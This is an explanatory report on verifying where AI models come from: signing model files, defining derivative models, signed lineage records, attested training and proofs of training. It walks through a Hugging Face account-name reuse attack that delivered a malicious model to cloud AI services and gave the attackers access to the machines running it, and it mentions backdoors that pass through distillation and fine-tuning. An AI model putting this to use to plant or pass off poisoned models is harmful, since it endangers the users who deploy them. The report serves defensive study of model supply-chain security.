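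Users therefore need to get the identity from somewhere else, such as the lab's website or an earlier release that they trust. Companies can list accepted signers in their deployment policy so that engineers do not have to decide each time. With Sigstore, the list should include the login provider as well as the address, because a less careful provider might vouch for someone else using the same address.

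Company certificates have a similar problem. For Granite 5.0 and later, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to verify the signature against a root certificate from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority with many other customers. Passing that check alone would show only that the signer had a suitable certificate under that root, so IBM also publishes the fingerprints (digests) of the certificates that should appear in the output. This works if users compare them, but they have to do it manually and can easily skip it.

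### Reused account names

Many programs fetch a model by its account name and model name, so whoever holds the account can change what those programs receive. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could re-register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account.

If the lab deleted its account, programs that fetch A would fail, and somebody would probably investigate. A transfer is more dangerous. Suppose another company buys the lab, moves A to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working and nobody updates their code. If a stranger then registers the old name and uploads a different model called A, the redirect stops and the programs download the stranger's model without any error.

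Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They found Hugging Face models on both services whose original accounts no longer existed, and registered one of those account names for each test. They then uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server. When they deployed the models through the cloud services, they gained access to the machines running them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could claim. After their report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models with missing owners and blocking their deployment. When they published in September, they wrote that the wider risk remained.

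They mainly advise pinning the model to a specific revision. The stranger's repository will not contain that revision, so the download fails instead of delivering the wrong model. They also suggest keeping a verified copy in one's own storage and searching code for names that someone could claim.

Checking a signature would also stop this attack, as long as the signer's identity doesn't depend on the hub account. If the identity is the account name, a stranger who takes over the name may be able to sign as the old owner. A hub could avoid this by never reissuing names, or by putting a permanent account number in the certificate. Email addresses have the same weakness if a company lets its domain expire.

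### Who signs models

NVIDIA, the clearest adopter, has signed all the models it publishes in the NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It uses a certificate that users download from NGC's own servers, so someone who took control of them could replace the certificate along with the models. Users are safer if they keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier download.

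IBM signs its open-weight Granite models on Hugging Face. It began with all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints, released in early October 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*. It used Sigstore with an IBM login up to version 4.2 and switched to DigiCert certificates from 5.0. IBM still calls model signing experimental and warns that it might make breaking changes.

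Kaggle, Google's data science site, has tried signing models automatically during upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub obtains a short-lived certificate in the uploader's name, signs the model and displays its status, so uploaders don't have to do anything new. The signature identifies only the account, so users looking for a Meta model would still have to know which account is Meta's. OpenSSF goes too far when it says they would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. Signing at upload also can't reveal tampering before the upload.

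Hugging Face hosts IBM's signature files but apparently does not check them or require other developers to provide them. In April 2025 Red Hat listed integration with Hugging Face among its hopes. Other large open-weight developers do not seem to have adopted OMS. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, for example, comes without an OMS signature file, so users have only the digests shown by Hugging Face and the account name.

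Nobody appears to have published figures on what share of models are signed. As a rough indication, a package tracker lists about 1,584 downloads a week for Sigstore's signing tool, very few compared with the millions of models on Hugging Face. That count could overstate use, because automated systems download packages repeatedly, or understate it, because some companies use internal copies, but it does not suggest that many people check signatures. Arif and colleagues likewise say that people rarely apply existing integrity policies to applications they run locally.

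The format has changed little. The type identifier in its statements is still at version 1.0, and the latest release of the reference tool is 1.1.1, from October 2025. Red Hat maintains its own version, *rh-model-signing*, as a technology preview. PyPI (2026), the main index of Python packages, dates its 1.0.1 release to 27 April 2026. The Red Hat version adds a command that computes a model's root digest without signing the model, and can sign models packaged as container images, which are common in cloud computing.

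### Post-quantum signatures

Most OMS signatures rely on elliptic-curve cryptography. A sufficiently large quantum computer could derive the private key from the public one and forge signatures. The SHA-256 digests in the manifest are much less vulnerable, so the signature could be replaced without changing the list of files.

OMS does not yet offer post-quantum signatures as a standard option. For hardware keys, its tool accepts only three elliptic curves. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that Sigstore deliberately fixed a single elliptic-curve algorithm in most of its code. Trail of Bits has since made the algorithm configurable in Sigstore's main services and written code for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard. Sigstore (2025) had already added ML-DSA to its message format so that people could experiment with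 it. It said the public service would wait for a well-tested version in the standard library of Go, the language its services are written in.

ML-DSA signatures are large. In *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (2026), Conner, of Red Hat, gives 3,309 bytes for a common variant, against about 72 for the present algorithm. This hardly matters to someone downloading a 65 GB model, but it does matter to a log that keeps an entry for every signature. Conner built three prototypes:

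| Prototype | Bundle size | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Present system, for comparison | 6.5 KB | No quantum protection |
| Post-quantum signatures on the log only | 16.9 KB | An attacker can still forge certificates, though the log would show it |
| Both kinds of signature in each certificate | 43.6 KB | Log entries grow from 1.7 to 19.3 KB |
| One post-quantum signature for a batch of certificates | 15.1 KB | Signers wait for a batch to fill, and all verification software has to change |

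None of the three approaches protects the signature on the model itself unless the signer also uses a post-quantum key. Conner left open which approach Sigstore should adopt and when. Some users face a deadline, since US policy for national security systems requires post-quantum algorithms in new products from January 2027.

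## What makes one model a derivative of another

The company's signature on model B shows who published B, but not whether B derives from A. That depends on the definition of "derives", and people who work on licensing, security and regulation use different ones. They mostly agree about an ordinary fine-tune like B, but disagree about models trained on another model's answers and models changed so much that little of the parent is left.

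### Five criteria

Causal descent is closest to the everyday meaning of "derivative". One model descends from another if the other's weights helped determine its own. B derives from A because the company started training from A's weights. C derives from B, and so from A, because the volunteer computed it from B's weights. Causal descent depends only on a model's history, which outsiders rarely see. B would still descend from A even if its weights had changed too much for anyone to notice a resemblance.

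Outsiders can see the weights, at least for open models. Two models trained separately from random starting points have almost unrelated weights even if they have the same shape, so a close match is hard to explain except by copying. But similarity can't define a derivative, because it has no direction. If any model with similar enough weights counted as a derivative, B and C would both qualify, but A would also be a derivative of B, and two companies' separate fine-tunes of A would be derivatives of each other. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by treating similarity only as evidence of descent.

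A third criterion is similarity of behaviour, because users care about what a model does. C gives nearly the same answers as B and would count as its derivative. Whether B derives from A is less clear, since B may differ from A on customer service and match it elsewhere. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) discusses comparing capability profiles or individual answers to help decide when a modified model is new. That could work well when the parent is known, but it is less useful for finding an unknown parent, because models trained separately on the same text may also give similar answers.

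NVIDIA's Nemotron models suggest that one model can behave like another without sharing its weights. Chang and colleagues sort 46 of them by their documented base weights: 27 started from Qwen models, nine from Meta's Llama and ten from NVIDIA's own. NVIDIA also documents using Qwen models to generate training data. In a comparison of behaviour, Qwen models made up 20.4% of the closest neighbours of the ten NVIDIA-based models, against 14.9% of the catalogue. In a comparison of weights, which used a smaller catalogue, the figures were 11.9% and 12.0%. Training on Qwen's outputs may have made the ten models behave more like Qwen, but the samples are tiny, and shared data or tokenizers could have the same effect.

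Shared architecture or code is the weakest criterion. B and C have A's architecture, but so does any model that someone trains from scratch with A's configuration file.

Finally, legal definitions can draw on any of these ideas. Drafters of a licence or regulation choose which models carry obligations, so whether B and C count as derivatives depends on the wording.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution

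In April 2026 Cisco, the networking company, published a Model Provenance Constitution, which is probably the most explicit attempt so far to settle the question. Cisco counts two models as related if a chain of cause and effect links the trained weights of one to those of the other, and not otherwise. Any of five conditions is enough:

- direct descent, where training starts from another model's trained weights
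- indirect descent, which means distillation from a teacher model
- mechanical transformation, which covers quantization, pruning, merging and format conversion
- identity, meaning a byte-for-byte copy
- transitivity, meaning any combination of these

So B is a direct descendant of A, C is a mechanical transformation of B, and transitivity links C to A.

Cisco also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not count as derivation, including a shared tokenizer, training objective or random seed. Llama 2 and Open LLaMA have the same architecture and tokenizer but are independent, because Open LLaMA's developers trained it from scratch. Even Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are independent. These exclusions make sense for licensing but could mislead for security, since poisoned training data could put the same backdoor into two models that share no weights.

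To label a pair as related, Cisco requires one of three kinds of evidence: documentation from the releasing organisation that names the parent and the method, verification of the checkpoints themselves, or third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. Doubtful pairs get the label "independent". Cisco's reason is that a false link can lead straight to a licensing accusation, while other reviews should catch a missed one. (Its own detection tool is less strict, as Cisco describes it: the first stage treats models with identical architecture specifications as related.)

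Defaulting to "independent" suits someone about to accuse a competitor, but not a security team that has found a backdoor in model A and wants a list of every model that might contain it. "Unknown" would be more accurate and would let each user decide how to treat such cases.

### Whether distillation counts

Cisco's inclusion of distillation is surprising in a definition about weights, because the student model receives none of the teacher's weights and may differ in size or architecture. Chang and colleagues, two of whom work at Cisco, narrow the rule to include "formal" distillation but currently exclude training on synthetic data alone.

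The line between distillation and training on synthetic data is hard to draw. In textbook distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually receive only the finished text, and training a student on that text looks much like training on synthetic data. Whether the student counts as a derivative could then depend on whether it was trained on the teacher's probabilities or only on its text.

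There are good reasons to count a distilled model as a derivative. If the teacher's weights had been different, the student's would have been too, even though the influence passes through text. The student gains capability from the teacher and can also inherit its faults. Chang and colleagues cite work in which specially built backdoors passed from teacher to student. If distillation didn't count, someone could also escape a licence by training a fresh model on the original's answers. Outsiders can't quantize or merge the weights of a closed model like Z, but any customer can collect its answers, so distillation is the main way for them to make anything resembling a derivative.

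The causal argument, however, would count too many models as derivatives. The web is full of text that models wrote, so almost any new model has learned something from dozens of others, and a family tree that included them all would be useless. Distillation is also a matter of degree, unlike starting from a checkpoint. It is harder to verify too, because the student and teacher may have no weights in common to compare, and the teacher's weights are often not public.

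On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). The agencies listed the models each company had targeted and described how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

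The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations in the spring, saying Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. Reuters has since reported that, in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation itself as a standard technique. They have a point about the technique, which *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) also calls legitimate and widely used. The complaint is about taking outputs from competitors' models at scale and in disguise.

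Even if every allegation is true, the companies copied no weights, so their models are not derivatives by strict weight descent. Under Cisco's rule, the answer depends on what "formal" means. The amount of text extracted doesn't settle the question either, because a little well-chosen text late in training can change a model a great deal. Paganini reports that the companies extracted billions of tokens. The small language models that the European Commission uses as examples were trained on between 3.3 and 36 trillion tokens, so ten billion would be at most 0.3% of the total, but that share probably understates the influence.

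Counting distillation as derivation also has odd results if derivation is transitive. The American coding tool Cursor has a model, Composer 2, based partly on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. If Moonshot had distilled a closed American model into Kimi 2.5, Composer 2 would be a derivative of that closed model too, even if Cursor's developers had never used it.

It is probably best to record both the links that pass on weights and those that don't, such as distillation, and to label them differently. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) mapped about 1.03 million derivation links on Hugging Face and labelled distillation separately from fine-tuning, merging, quantization and other types. With such labels, someone checking a licence can follow only the links that passed on weights, while someone tracing a backdoor can follow all of them.

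### Hard cases

The criteria agree about C and largely about B, but they diverge on less ordinary models:

| Model, compared with its possible parent | Causal descent | Similar weights | Similar behaviour | Same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten fine-tunes of A, compared with one of the ten | yes | yes, but closer to A | varies | yes |
| A with half its layers removed, then retrained | yes | only after matching up the layers | often | no |
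| Trained from scratch on A's data | no | no | often | if the developer chose it |
| A after extremely long further training | yes | little | varies | yes |
| An adapter for A, published alone | yes, for Cisco | nothing to compare | nothing to compare | no |

Cisco's rule counts all ten fine-tunes as parents of the merge, however small their share. A search for the model with the most similar weights would instead find the grandparent, A. Suppose each fine-tune lies at distance 1 from A, in a direction unrelated to the others. Their changes partly cancel when averaged, so the merge is only 1/√10, or about 0.32, from A, but √0.9, or about 0.95, from each parent.

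A merge can also inherit ten licences with conflicting terms. Xu and colleagues looked at merges with at least one parent whose licence restricted harmful uses. Developers gave a permissive licence to 6.6% of the merges that also had parents without such restrictions, and to 4.5% of those whose parents all had them. The difference is small and may partly reflect the age of the repositories.

Cisco, which lists structural modification with inherited weights among the mechanisms of derivation, counts a pruned and retrained model as a derivative. A test for shared architecture would miss such a model.

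A model trained from scratch on A's data is not a derivative of A, even if it uses the same random seed. If a second team used the same code, data, seed and hardware, and every step were repeatable, it would get A's exact bytes without copying anything. Cisco counts byte-for-byte copies as linked and runs with a shared seed as independent, so whether an identical model is a derivative presumably depends on whether anyone copied the file. Large training runs rarely repeat exactly, so in practice a matching digest is still excellent evidence of copying.

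Very long further training is the hardest case for causal descent. If a company trained A on ten times its original data, the starting point might hardly affect the result, and calling the new model a derivative would be true but uninformative. The link is still worth recording, because Chang and colleagues cite evidence that backdoors can survive fine-tuning, and nobody can say in advance how much training removes one. The case for no longer applying A's licence to the new model is stronger than the case for leaving the link out of the record.

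An adapter published alone contains none of A's weights, but Cisco counts it as a derivative because every step of its training used them. A licence that applied only to copies of A might not cover the adapter, although it would cover the model a user gets by merging the two.

### Definitions in open-weight licences

Three licences in wide use treat derivatives very differently.

Google's Gemma Terms of Use, which cover its Gemma 3 models, have the broadest definition. A "Model Derivative" includes modifications of Gemma, works based on it, and any model made to perform similarly by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs. Google explicitly includes distillation and training on synthetic data from Gemma, though the outputs themselves are not derivatives.

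Meta's licences since Llama 3.1 mention derivative works but do not define the term for models. They require anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to train or improve a model, and then distributes that model, to begin its name with "Llama". This rule covers distilled models whether or not they are derivatives.

The Apache License 2.0, which covers OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, was written for software in 2004. It defines a derivative work as one that is based on the original and whose changes, as a whole, amount to an original work of authorship. A fine-tune like B might meet that test, if weights can be works of authorship at all, which is uncertain. A quantized copy like C probably does not, because rounding numbers involves no authorship. It looks more like what the licence calls "Object form", the result of a mechanical transformation. The distinction makes little practical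 difference, since the licence allows people to redistribute both.

Suppose a start-up trains a model, D, from random weights on text that it generated with Gemma 3, hoping to match Gemma's performance. D is a derivative under Google's terms. It is not a derivative by descent or similarity of weights, nor under Cisco's rule if the text counts as mere synthetic data. If the start-up had used the same method with *gpt-oss-120b* instead, Apache's definition would almost certainly not cover D either.

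EU law limits what a licence can demand of derivatives if the publisher wants the lighter rules for open-source models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the licence may require attribution, or distribution on the same or comparable terms, but it may not require companies to seek extra permission once they pass some number of monthly users. Meta's licences require this above 700 million monthly users.

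### The European Union's threshold for modifiers

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document it and summarise its training data, among other duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

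For many language models the guidelines estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. If A has 8 billion parameters and the lab trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and the company fine-tuned B on 100 million tokens, then:

```
Training A:        6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
Threshold:         one third of that           = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP
Fine-tuning B:     6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP
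```

The company used one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. It would need to train on 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the lab used, to reach the threshold. The volunteer who made C did no training in the ordinary sense and is also far below it.

If the company can't find out or estimate A's compute, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. For A, the fixed threshold is equivalent to about 700 billion tokens, so a modifier who knows less about the parent becomes a provider sooner.

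The threshold still appears to apply. The European Commission repeats it in its answers to questions about the Act, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July 2026 amendments, lists no change to it. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. But the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

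A model that crosses the threshold is still a derivative of its parent, but its modifier takes on duties. The Commission normally limits these to the modification and its new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also meet the stricter rules for such models.

Who modifies a model matters as much as its weights. When a provider develops its own model further, the Commission treats every version from the same large pre-training run as one model. If the lab that built model A fine-tuned it exactly as the company did and got identical weights, the lab's version would still legally be A.

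*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines do not specify whether one company's successive modifications count together toward the threshold, or who must update the documentation when a modification falls below it. Orrick infers that the original provider must update it, unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. That duty would be strange for open weights, because the original provider may never learn that the modified model exists.

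With closed weights, the lab at least knows about the modification. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through a service without handing over the weights. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment of whether the customer or the developer is the modifier, but suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor. If a customer fine-tuned Z this way, the lab might therefore count as the modifier, even though the customer chose the data.

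## Recording parentage in signed statements

Under any definition of a derivative, someone has to record which models came from which. Bin Adil and Aamir describe parentage on Hugging Face as "almost entirely on the honor system", and cite earlier work that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models there. Some of those models were trained from scratch and have no parent. A signed record would at least establish who made a claim about parentage and which files it concerns.

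### The record and the graph

A lineage record is a signed statement that one model came from one or more others. It contains the digests of the parents and the child, the operation, any other inputs, the tools, the date and the signer. For the hypothetical models A, B and C, with invented and shortened digests, the records might look like this:

```
            Record 1           Record 2            Record 3
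child       9b1f... (A)        51ae... (B)         d20c... (C)
parents     none               9b1f... (A)         51ae... (B)
operation   training from      fine-tuning         quantization
            random weights                         to 4 bits
inputs      web text           service records     none
            08d3...            77b0...
tools       training code      training script     quantizer
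            b6e2...            e3c9...             1f64...
date        3 Feb 2026         20 Apr 2026         2 May 2026
signer      the lab            the company         the volunteer
```

Together the records form a graph of checkpoints, with arrows from parents to children. A parent has to exist before its child, so the graph should have no cycles. Accurate records can still produce one if somebody converts a bfloat16 checkpoint to 32 bits and back, because the result may have the same bytes, and therefore the same digest, as the original. Somebody could also create a cycle by signing a false record that lists a checkpoint as a child of its own descendant.

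One remedy is for each record to include the digest of the parent's record as well as the digest of the parent. Two records would then have to contain each other's digests to form a cycle, and nobody knows a practical way to construct such a pair.

### Walking the chain from C to A

Suppose a user has downloaded C and wants to know where it came from. She

1. hashes C and finds a record whose child has that digest
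2. checks the record's signature and decides whether she accepts the signer
3. reads the parent's digest and finds a record whose child has that digest
4. repeats this until she reaches a record with no parents.

She can then compare A's digest with the one in the lab's signed manifest. She never needs the weights of A or B. Checking a signature takes well under a millisecond, far less time than hashing C, so signature checks are unlikely to cause the verification bottleneck that Spoczynski and Melara worry about for models with dozens of contributors.

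If the company never wrote Record 2, the user can trace C back only as far as B. The volunteer has stated that C came from files with the digest 51ae..., and if the company signed B's manifest, she knows who published those files. Nothing connects them to A, even though the lab's own record is in order. An unsigned Record 2 is hardly better, because anyone could have written or altered it. B's model card may list A as the parent, but only by name, so she would still have to guess which version of A the company used.

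If 40% of models had a documented parent and the missing records were spread at random, only 16% of two-step chains and about 6% of three-step chains would be complete. CoSAI expects many suppliers to lack the necessary records and advises companies to preserve partial verification when that happens. A sensible way to do this is to report where the documented chain stops, instead of only pass or fail. Record 1 also needs the word "none" so that users can distinguish a model that has no parents from one whose maker left the field blank.

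### A merge with two parents

Suppose a hobbyist merges B with E, another company's fine-tune of A, to make model M:

```
child       a47e... (M)
parents     51ae... (B), share 0.7
            6c88... (E), share 0.3
operation   weighted average, rounded to bfloat16
inputs      none
tools       merging script 30fd...
date        11 Jun 2026
signer      the hobbyist
```

This record adds two arrows to the graph. A verifier has to follow both, and both should lead back to A. If E's maker wrote no record, software that stopped at the first complete path would report M as fully traced, because the path through B is complete. That might be enough for crediting the lab, but it isn't enough for security, since E could have introduced a backdoor.

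### What existing formats bind

A record binds an item if it contains the item's digest, which lets a reader check whether she has the same item. A record that contains only a name or some text describes the item without binding it. The signature protects the contents of either kind of record from later changes, but a signed note that B is "based on model A" does not identify any particular files.

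The OMS signatures that NVIDIA and IBM use are in-toto statements that list the child's files and have no field for parents. CoSAI notes that other documents can cite the signature's root digest. One such document could be a provenance record under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF framework for recording how a build system produced a file. SLSA records are also in-toto statements, and a parent's digest fits naturally in their list of inputs. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) reports that some people have begun to use SLSA for fine-tuning. In-toto also lets a project's owner specify who may carry out each step and in what order, so that a verifier can reject a chain with a missing step.

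CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for bills of materials, which list a product's components. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, dismisses their account of lineage as metadata without cryptographic verification, which is a little harsh because both formats can include digests and a publisher can sign the file. But the digests are optional, and a bill that gives only the parent's name is still valid.

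C2PA is a standard for recording the history of photographs and other media in signed manifests. Atlas, a system from Intel Labs, adapts these manifests to models.

| Format | Binds by digest | Only describes, or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OMS | The child's files | Has no field for parents |
| SLSA provenance | The child, and inputs if the builder lists their digests | The procedure and its settings |
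| CycloneDX, SPDX | Components, if the author adds digests | Often parentage, data and licences |
| C2PA in Atlas | All inputs and outputs, and the inputs' own records | Training settings |
| Sharif's draft | Training data, and the parent of a quantized copy | Has no field for the parents of a fine-tune or merge |

Sharif's document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for internet protocols. The IETF has not endorsed it. Version 00 appeared on 31 March 2026 and expired on 2 October, apparently without a successor.

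The draft proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each model answer. Its best part is the record for quantized copies, which binds the full-precision weights, the quantized file and the quantizing program. The record also gives the rounding error for each layer, so a verifier with both files could spot a layer that someone had heavily altered. Record 3 would fit this format well, but Record 2 would not fit anywhere, because the draft's record for ordinary weights cites the training data but no parent. The draft's instructions for checking a full chain also omit the quantization record, so a verifier who followed them literally would skip the link from C to B.

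### CoSAI's maturity levels

CoSAI divides the adoption of model signing into three levels:

1. **Basic artifact integrity.** The publisher signs the model as a single object.
2. **Signature chaining and lineage.** Signed links connect the model to the models and other components it depends on.
3. **Structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration.** Publishers also sign detailed statements about development, properties and compliance, and companies check these automatically against their own rules.

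With records 1 to 3, the chain from A to C would reach level 2. NVIDIA's and IBM's signatures are at level 1, the highest that the OMS tool supports so far. The levels measure how much a publisher signs, not how much anyone has checked, so a company that signed a false statement of parentage would still reach level 2.

### False and missing parents

The main objection to lineage records is that the child model's maker writes them. The signature would still be valid if the company listed a model with a more convenient licence as B's parent, left out one of several parents, or claimed to have trained B from scratch.

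Some makers give misleading accounts of their models. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Reflection-70B, whose publisher marketed it in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune. Other people discredited the claims by comparing the model's weights with those of existing models.

There are four main ways to make such lies harder:

| Safeguard | Against a false parent | Against an omitted parent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
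| Countersignature by the parent's publisher | Works if the publisher checks and verifiers insist on it | No help | The publisher's time |
| Dated log entry | Only stops later changes to the story | Only stops later changes to the story | Very low |
| Attested training run | Works for that run | Works only if the chain goes back far enough | Under 8% to 36% more training time in tests |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Works for that run | Works only if the chain goes back far enough | Roughly 1,000 times the original computation |

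**Countersignatures.** The lab could sign a statement that B, identified by its digest, derives from A. If users insisted on such statements, strangers could no longer pass off their models as descendants of A. CoSAI's scheme already lets anyone attach signed claims to someone else's model. But the lab didn't observe B's training, so unless it compares the weights or reruns the training, it can only repeat what the company told it.

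Countersigning would also take considerable work because Hugging Face hosts so many derivatives, and a lab could refuse to countersign for a competitor. Above all, a company that wants to hide its use of A will not ask the lab to confirm it.

A public log such as Rekor can show that a record existed by a certain date. If the company claims to have trained B from scratch and later changes its story, the original entry remains in the log. The log is more useful if the company enters the parent's digest before training, because the company must then name the parent before it knows how B will turn out. It could still lie at that point, or enter several candidates and later cite whichever one suits it, although anyone monitoring the log would see the others.

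### Attested training runs

Special hardware can produce the record instead of the company. Atlas runs the training job in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor isolated from the machine's operator. Software running alongside the job hashes every input and output file. When the job ends, a key generated inside the environment signs these hashes together with evidence of which software ran. Each record also includes the hashes of its inputs' records, which links the records into a chain. A modified version of Rekor stores them.

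With this arrangement, the company could not train from A while listing another model as the parent, because the software would have hashed the file the job read.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, an old and small language model, and a search-ranking model in versions built on two 2-billion-parameter models. Training with Atlas took less than 8% longer. They call the tests preliminary and say that support for attesting GPUs was still a problem. Large models are trained almost entirely on GPUs, so the result is weak evidence of how much overhead Atlas would add for them.

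Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, consider it impractical to fine-tune large models entirely inside protected hardware. In their system, AFTUNE, the provider fine-tunes on ordinary GPUs, saves intermediate results at regular points and sends the customer digests of them. The customer then picks some blocks, each covering a few layers over a few training steps. A protected processor repeats only those blocks and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

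This slowed training by 18 to 36% for an 8-billion-parameter model and by 11 to 28% for a 14-billion-parameter one. It also needed 179 to 304 GB of storage for every 2,048 training examples with the larger model.

Checking a random sample of blocks can miss tampering. If a provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks, a customer who checks ten has about a 65% chance of catching it. If the provider tampers with only one, the chance falls to 1%. Parentage is easier to check because training from a different model affects every block. The customer can compare the starting weights with the parent's published digest, then check one block at each step to make sure the provider didn't switch models later.

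Attestation covers only the run that took place under it. A company that wanted to hide its use of A could first fine-tune A on ordinary machines, then start an attested run from the result. The record would correctly identify the starting checkpoint, but no earlier record would show where it came from. A cautious verifier would accept only chains that end in a model she already trusts or in an attested run from random weights. Even such a chain could omit a parent if the company trained B on another model's answers, because the record would contain the dataset's digest but would not identify the other model.

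### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a computation followed stated rules without seeing its private inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses such proofs to show that someone trained a particular model correctly on a particular dataset, while keeping both secret. For lineage, the company would prove that B's weights result from applying a stated procedure to A's, and the verifier would not have to trust a chip maker. The procedure stays public, which some developers will dislike because it is often a trade secret, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes.

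These proofs still take a lot of time and memory. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a system for proving the training of adapters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested it on an A100 GPU with 2,048 tokens per step. Proving one step took 253 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model and 327 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model also needed more memory than a 40 GB card has.

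Xia and colleagues put the computing time for the smaller model at about 11,100 times that of an ordinary step. This is probably too high, because it implies that an ordinary step takes only 23 milliseconds. Even at its theoretical peak, an A100 would need nearly 0.2 seconds to run the whole model forwards and backwards. VeriLoRA's developers reported a factor of about 1,000, which is more plausible.

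If the company had trained B as an adapter on 100 million tokens, the training would have taken about 49,000 such steps. At 253 seconds per step, one GPU would need 143 days to prove a run that might have taken a few hours, though many GPUs could share the work. Checking the proofs one at a time, at 40 seconds each, would take another 22 days.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) combines the proofs for all the steps into one that a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds. It reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, also for adapters and 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues point out that the paper does not give the model's size, so nobody can make a fair comparison, even though the proving looks much faster.

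Proving a large model's entire training is currently impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls it "prohibitively expensive" and instead proves the easier claim that a fixed but secret checkpoint reaches a certain score on text that an auditor chooses afterwards. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Such a proof could support a claim about B's abilities but not about its parentage, because a model with entirely different ancestors could reach the same score.

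Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more optimistic about the largest models. Their plan relies on recording digests throughout training. According to Xia and colleagues, it still lacks some of the equipment it needs, such as devices that can monitor traffic between processors at full speed.

Cheaper proofs would still leave the problem of earlier, unrecorded training.

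### When the parent is closed

Anyone who downloads A can compute its digest and cite it. Only the lab can do this for its closed model, Z. Suppose a customer fine-tunes Z through the lab's service and calls the result Y. Jin and colleagues note that customers of such services can use the tuned model only through the provider, so she has the files of neither Z nor Y. Her record could contain only the names Z and Y, without digests. The lab might use the name Z for several checkpoints over a year, and she could not tell whether it had fine-tuned Z or a cheaper model.

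The lab could sign a record containing both digests. Its signature would also be stronger evidence of parentage than a countersignature on an open model's descendant, because the lab ran the training itself. But if the lab keeps Z's digest secret, outsiders cannot connect the record to anything else.

The lab could instead publish a signed and dated digest of Z when it releases the service. Nobody can work backwards from a digest to the weights, but anyone could check whether a file they already have matches it. If Z were an unmodified open model under a new name, people could find out by comparing digests, provided the file format was the same. A thief could also use the digest to prove to a buyer that a stolen copy was genuine.

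A lab that objected to this could publish a commitment, made by hashing Z's digest together with a long random number, r:

commitment = H(r, digest of Z)

Outsiders can't test guesses without r. The lab can later give r and access to the weights to an auditor or a court, who can then recompute the commitment. The lab cannot find another model that fits the commitment.

Customers' records could then cite the commitment instead of a bare name. Two customers could tell whether the lab claimed to have started from the same checkpoint for both of their models. If the lab replaced Z under the same name, it would have to publish a new commitment or risk an auditor finding the mismatch.

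The commitment alone does not show that the lab used those weights to make Y. AFTUNE can supply that evidence because its design assumes the provider has published a digest of the base model. The protected processor checks the run on the provider's premises and returns only the results, so the customer never sees the weights.

None of this reveals Z's own parents. If the lab had built Z on somebody else's open model and signed a record with "none" in the parents field, the commitment would still match and every audit of Y would pass.

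## Checking a derivation by repeating it

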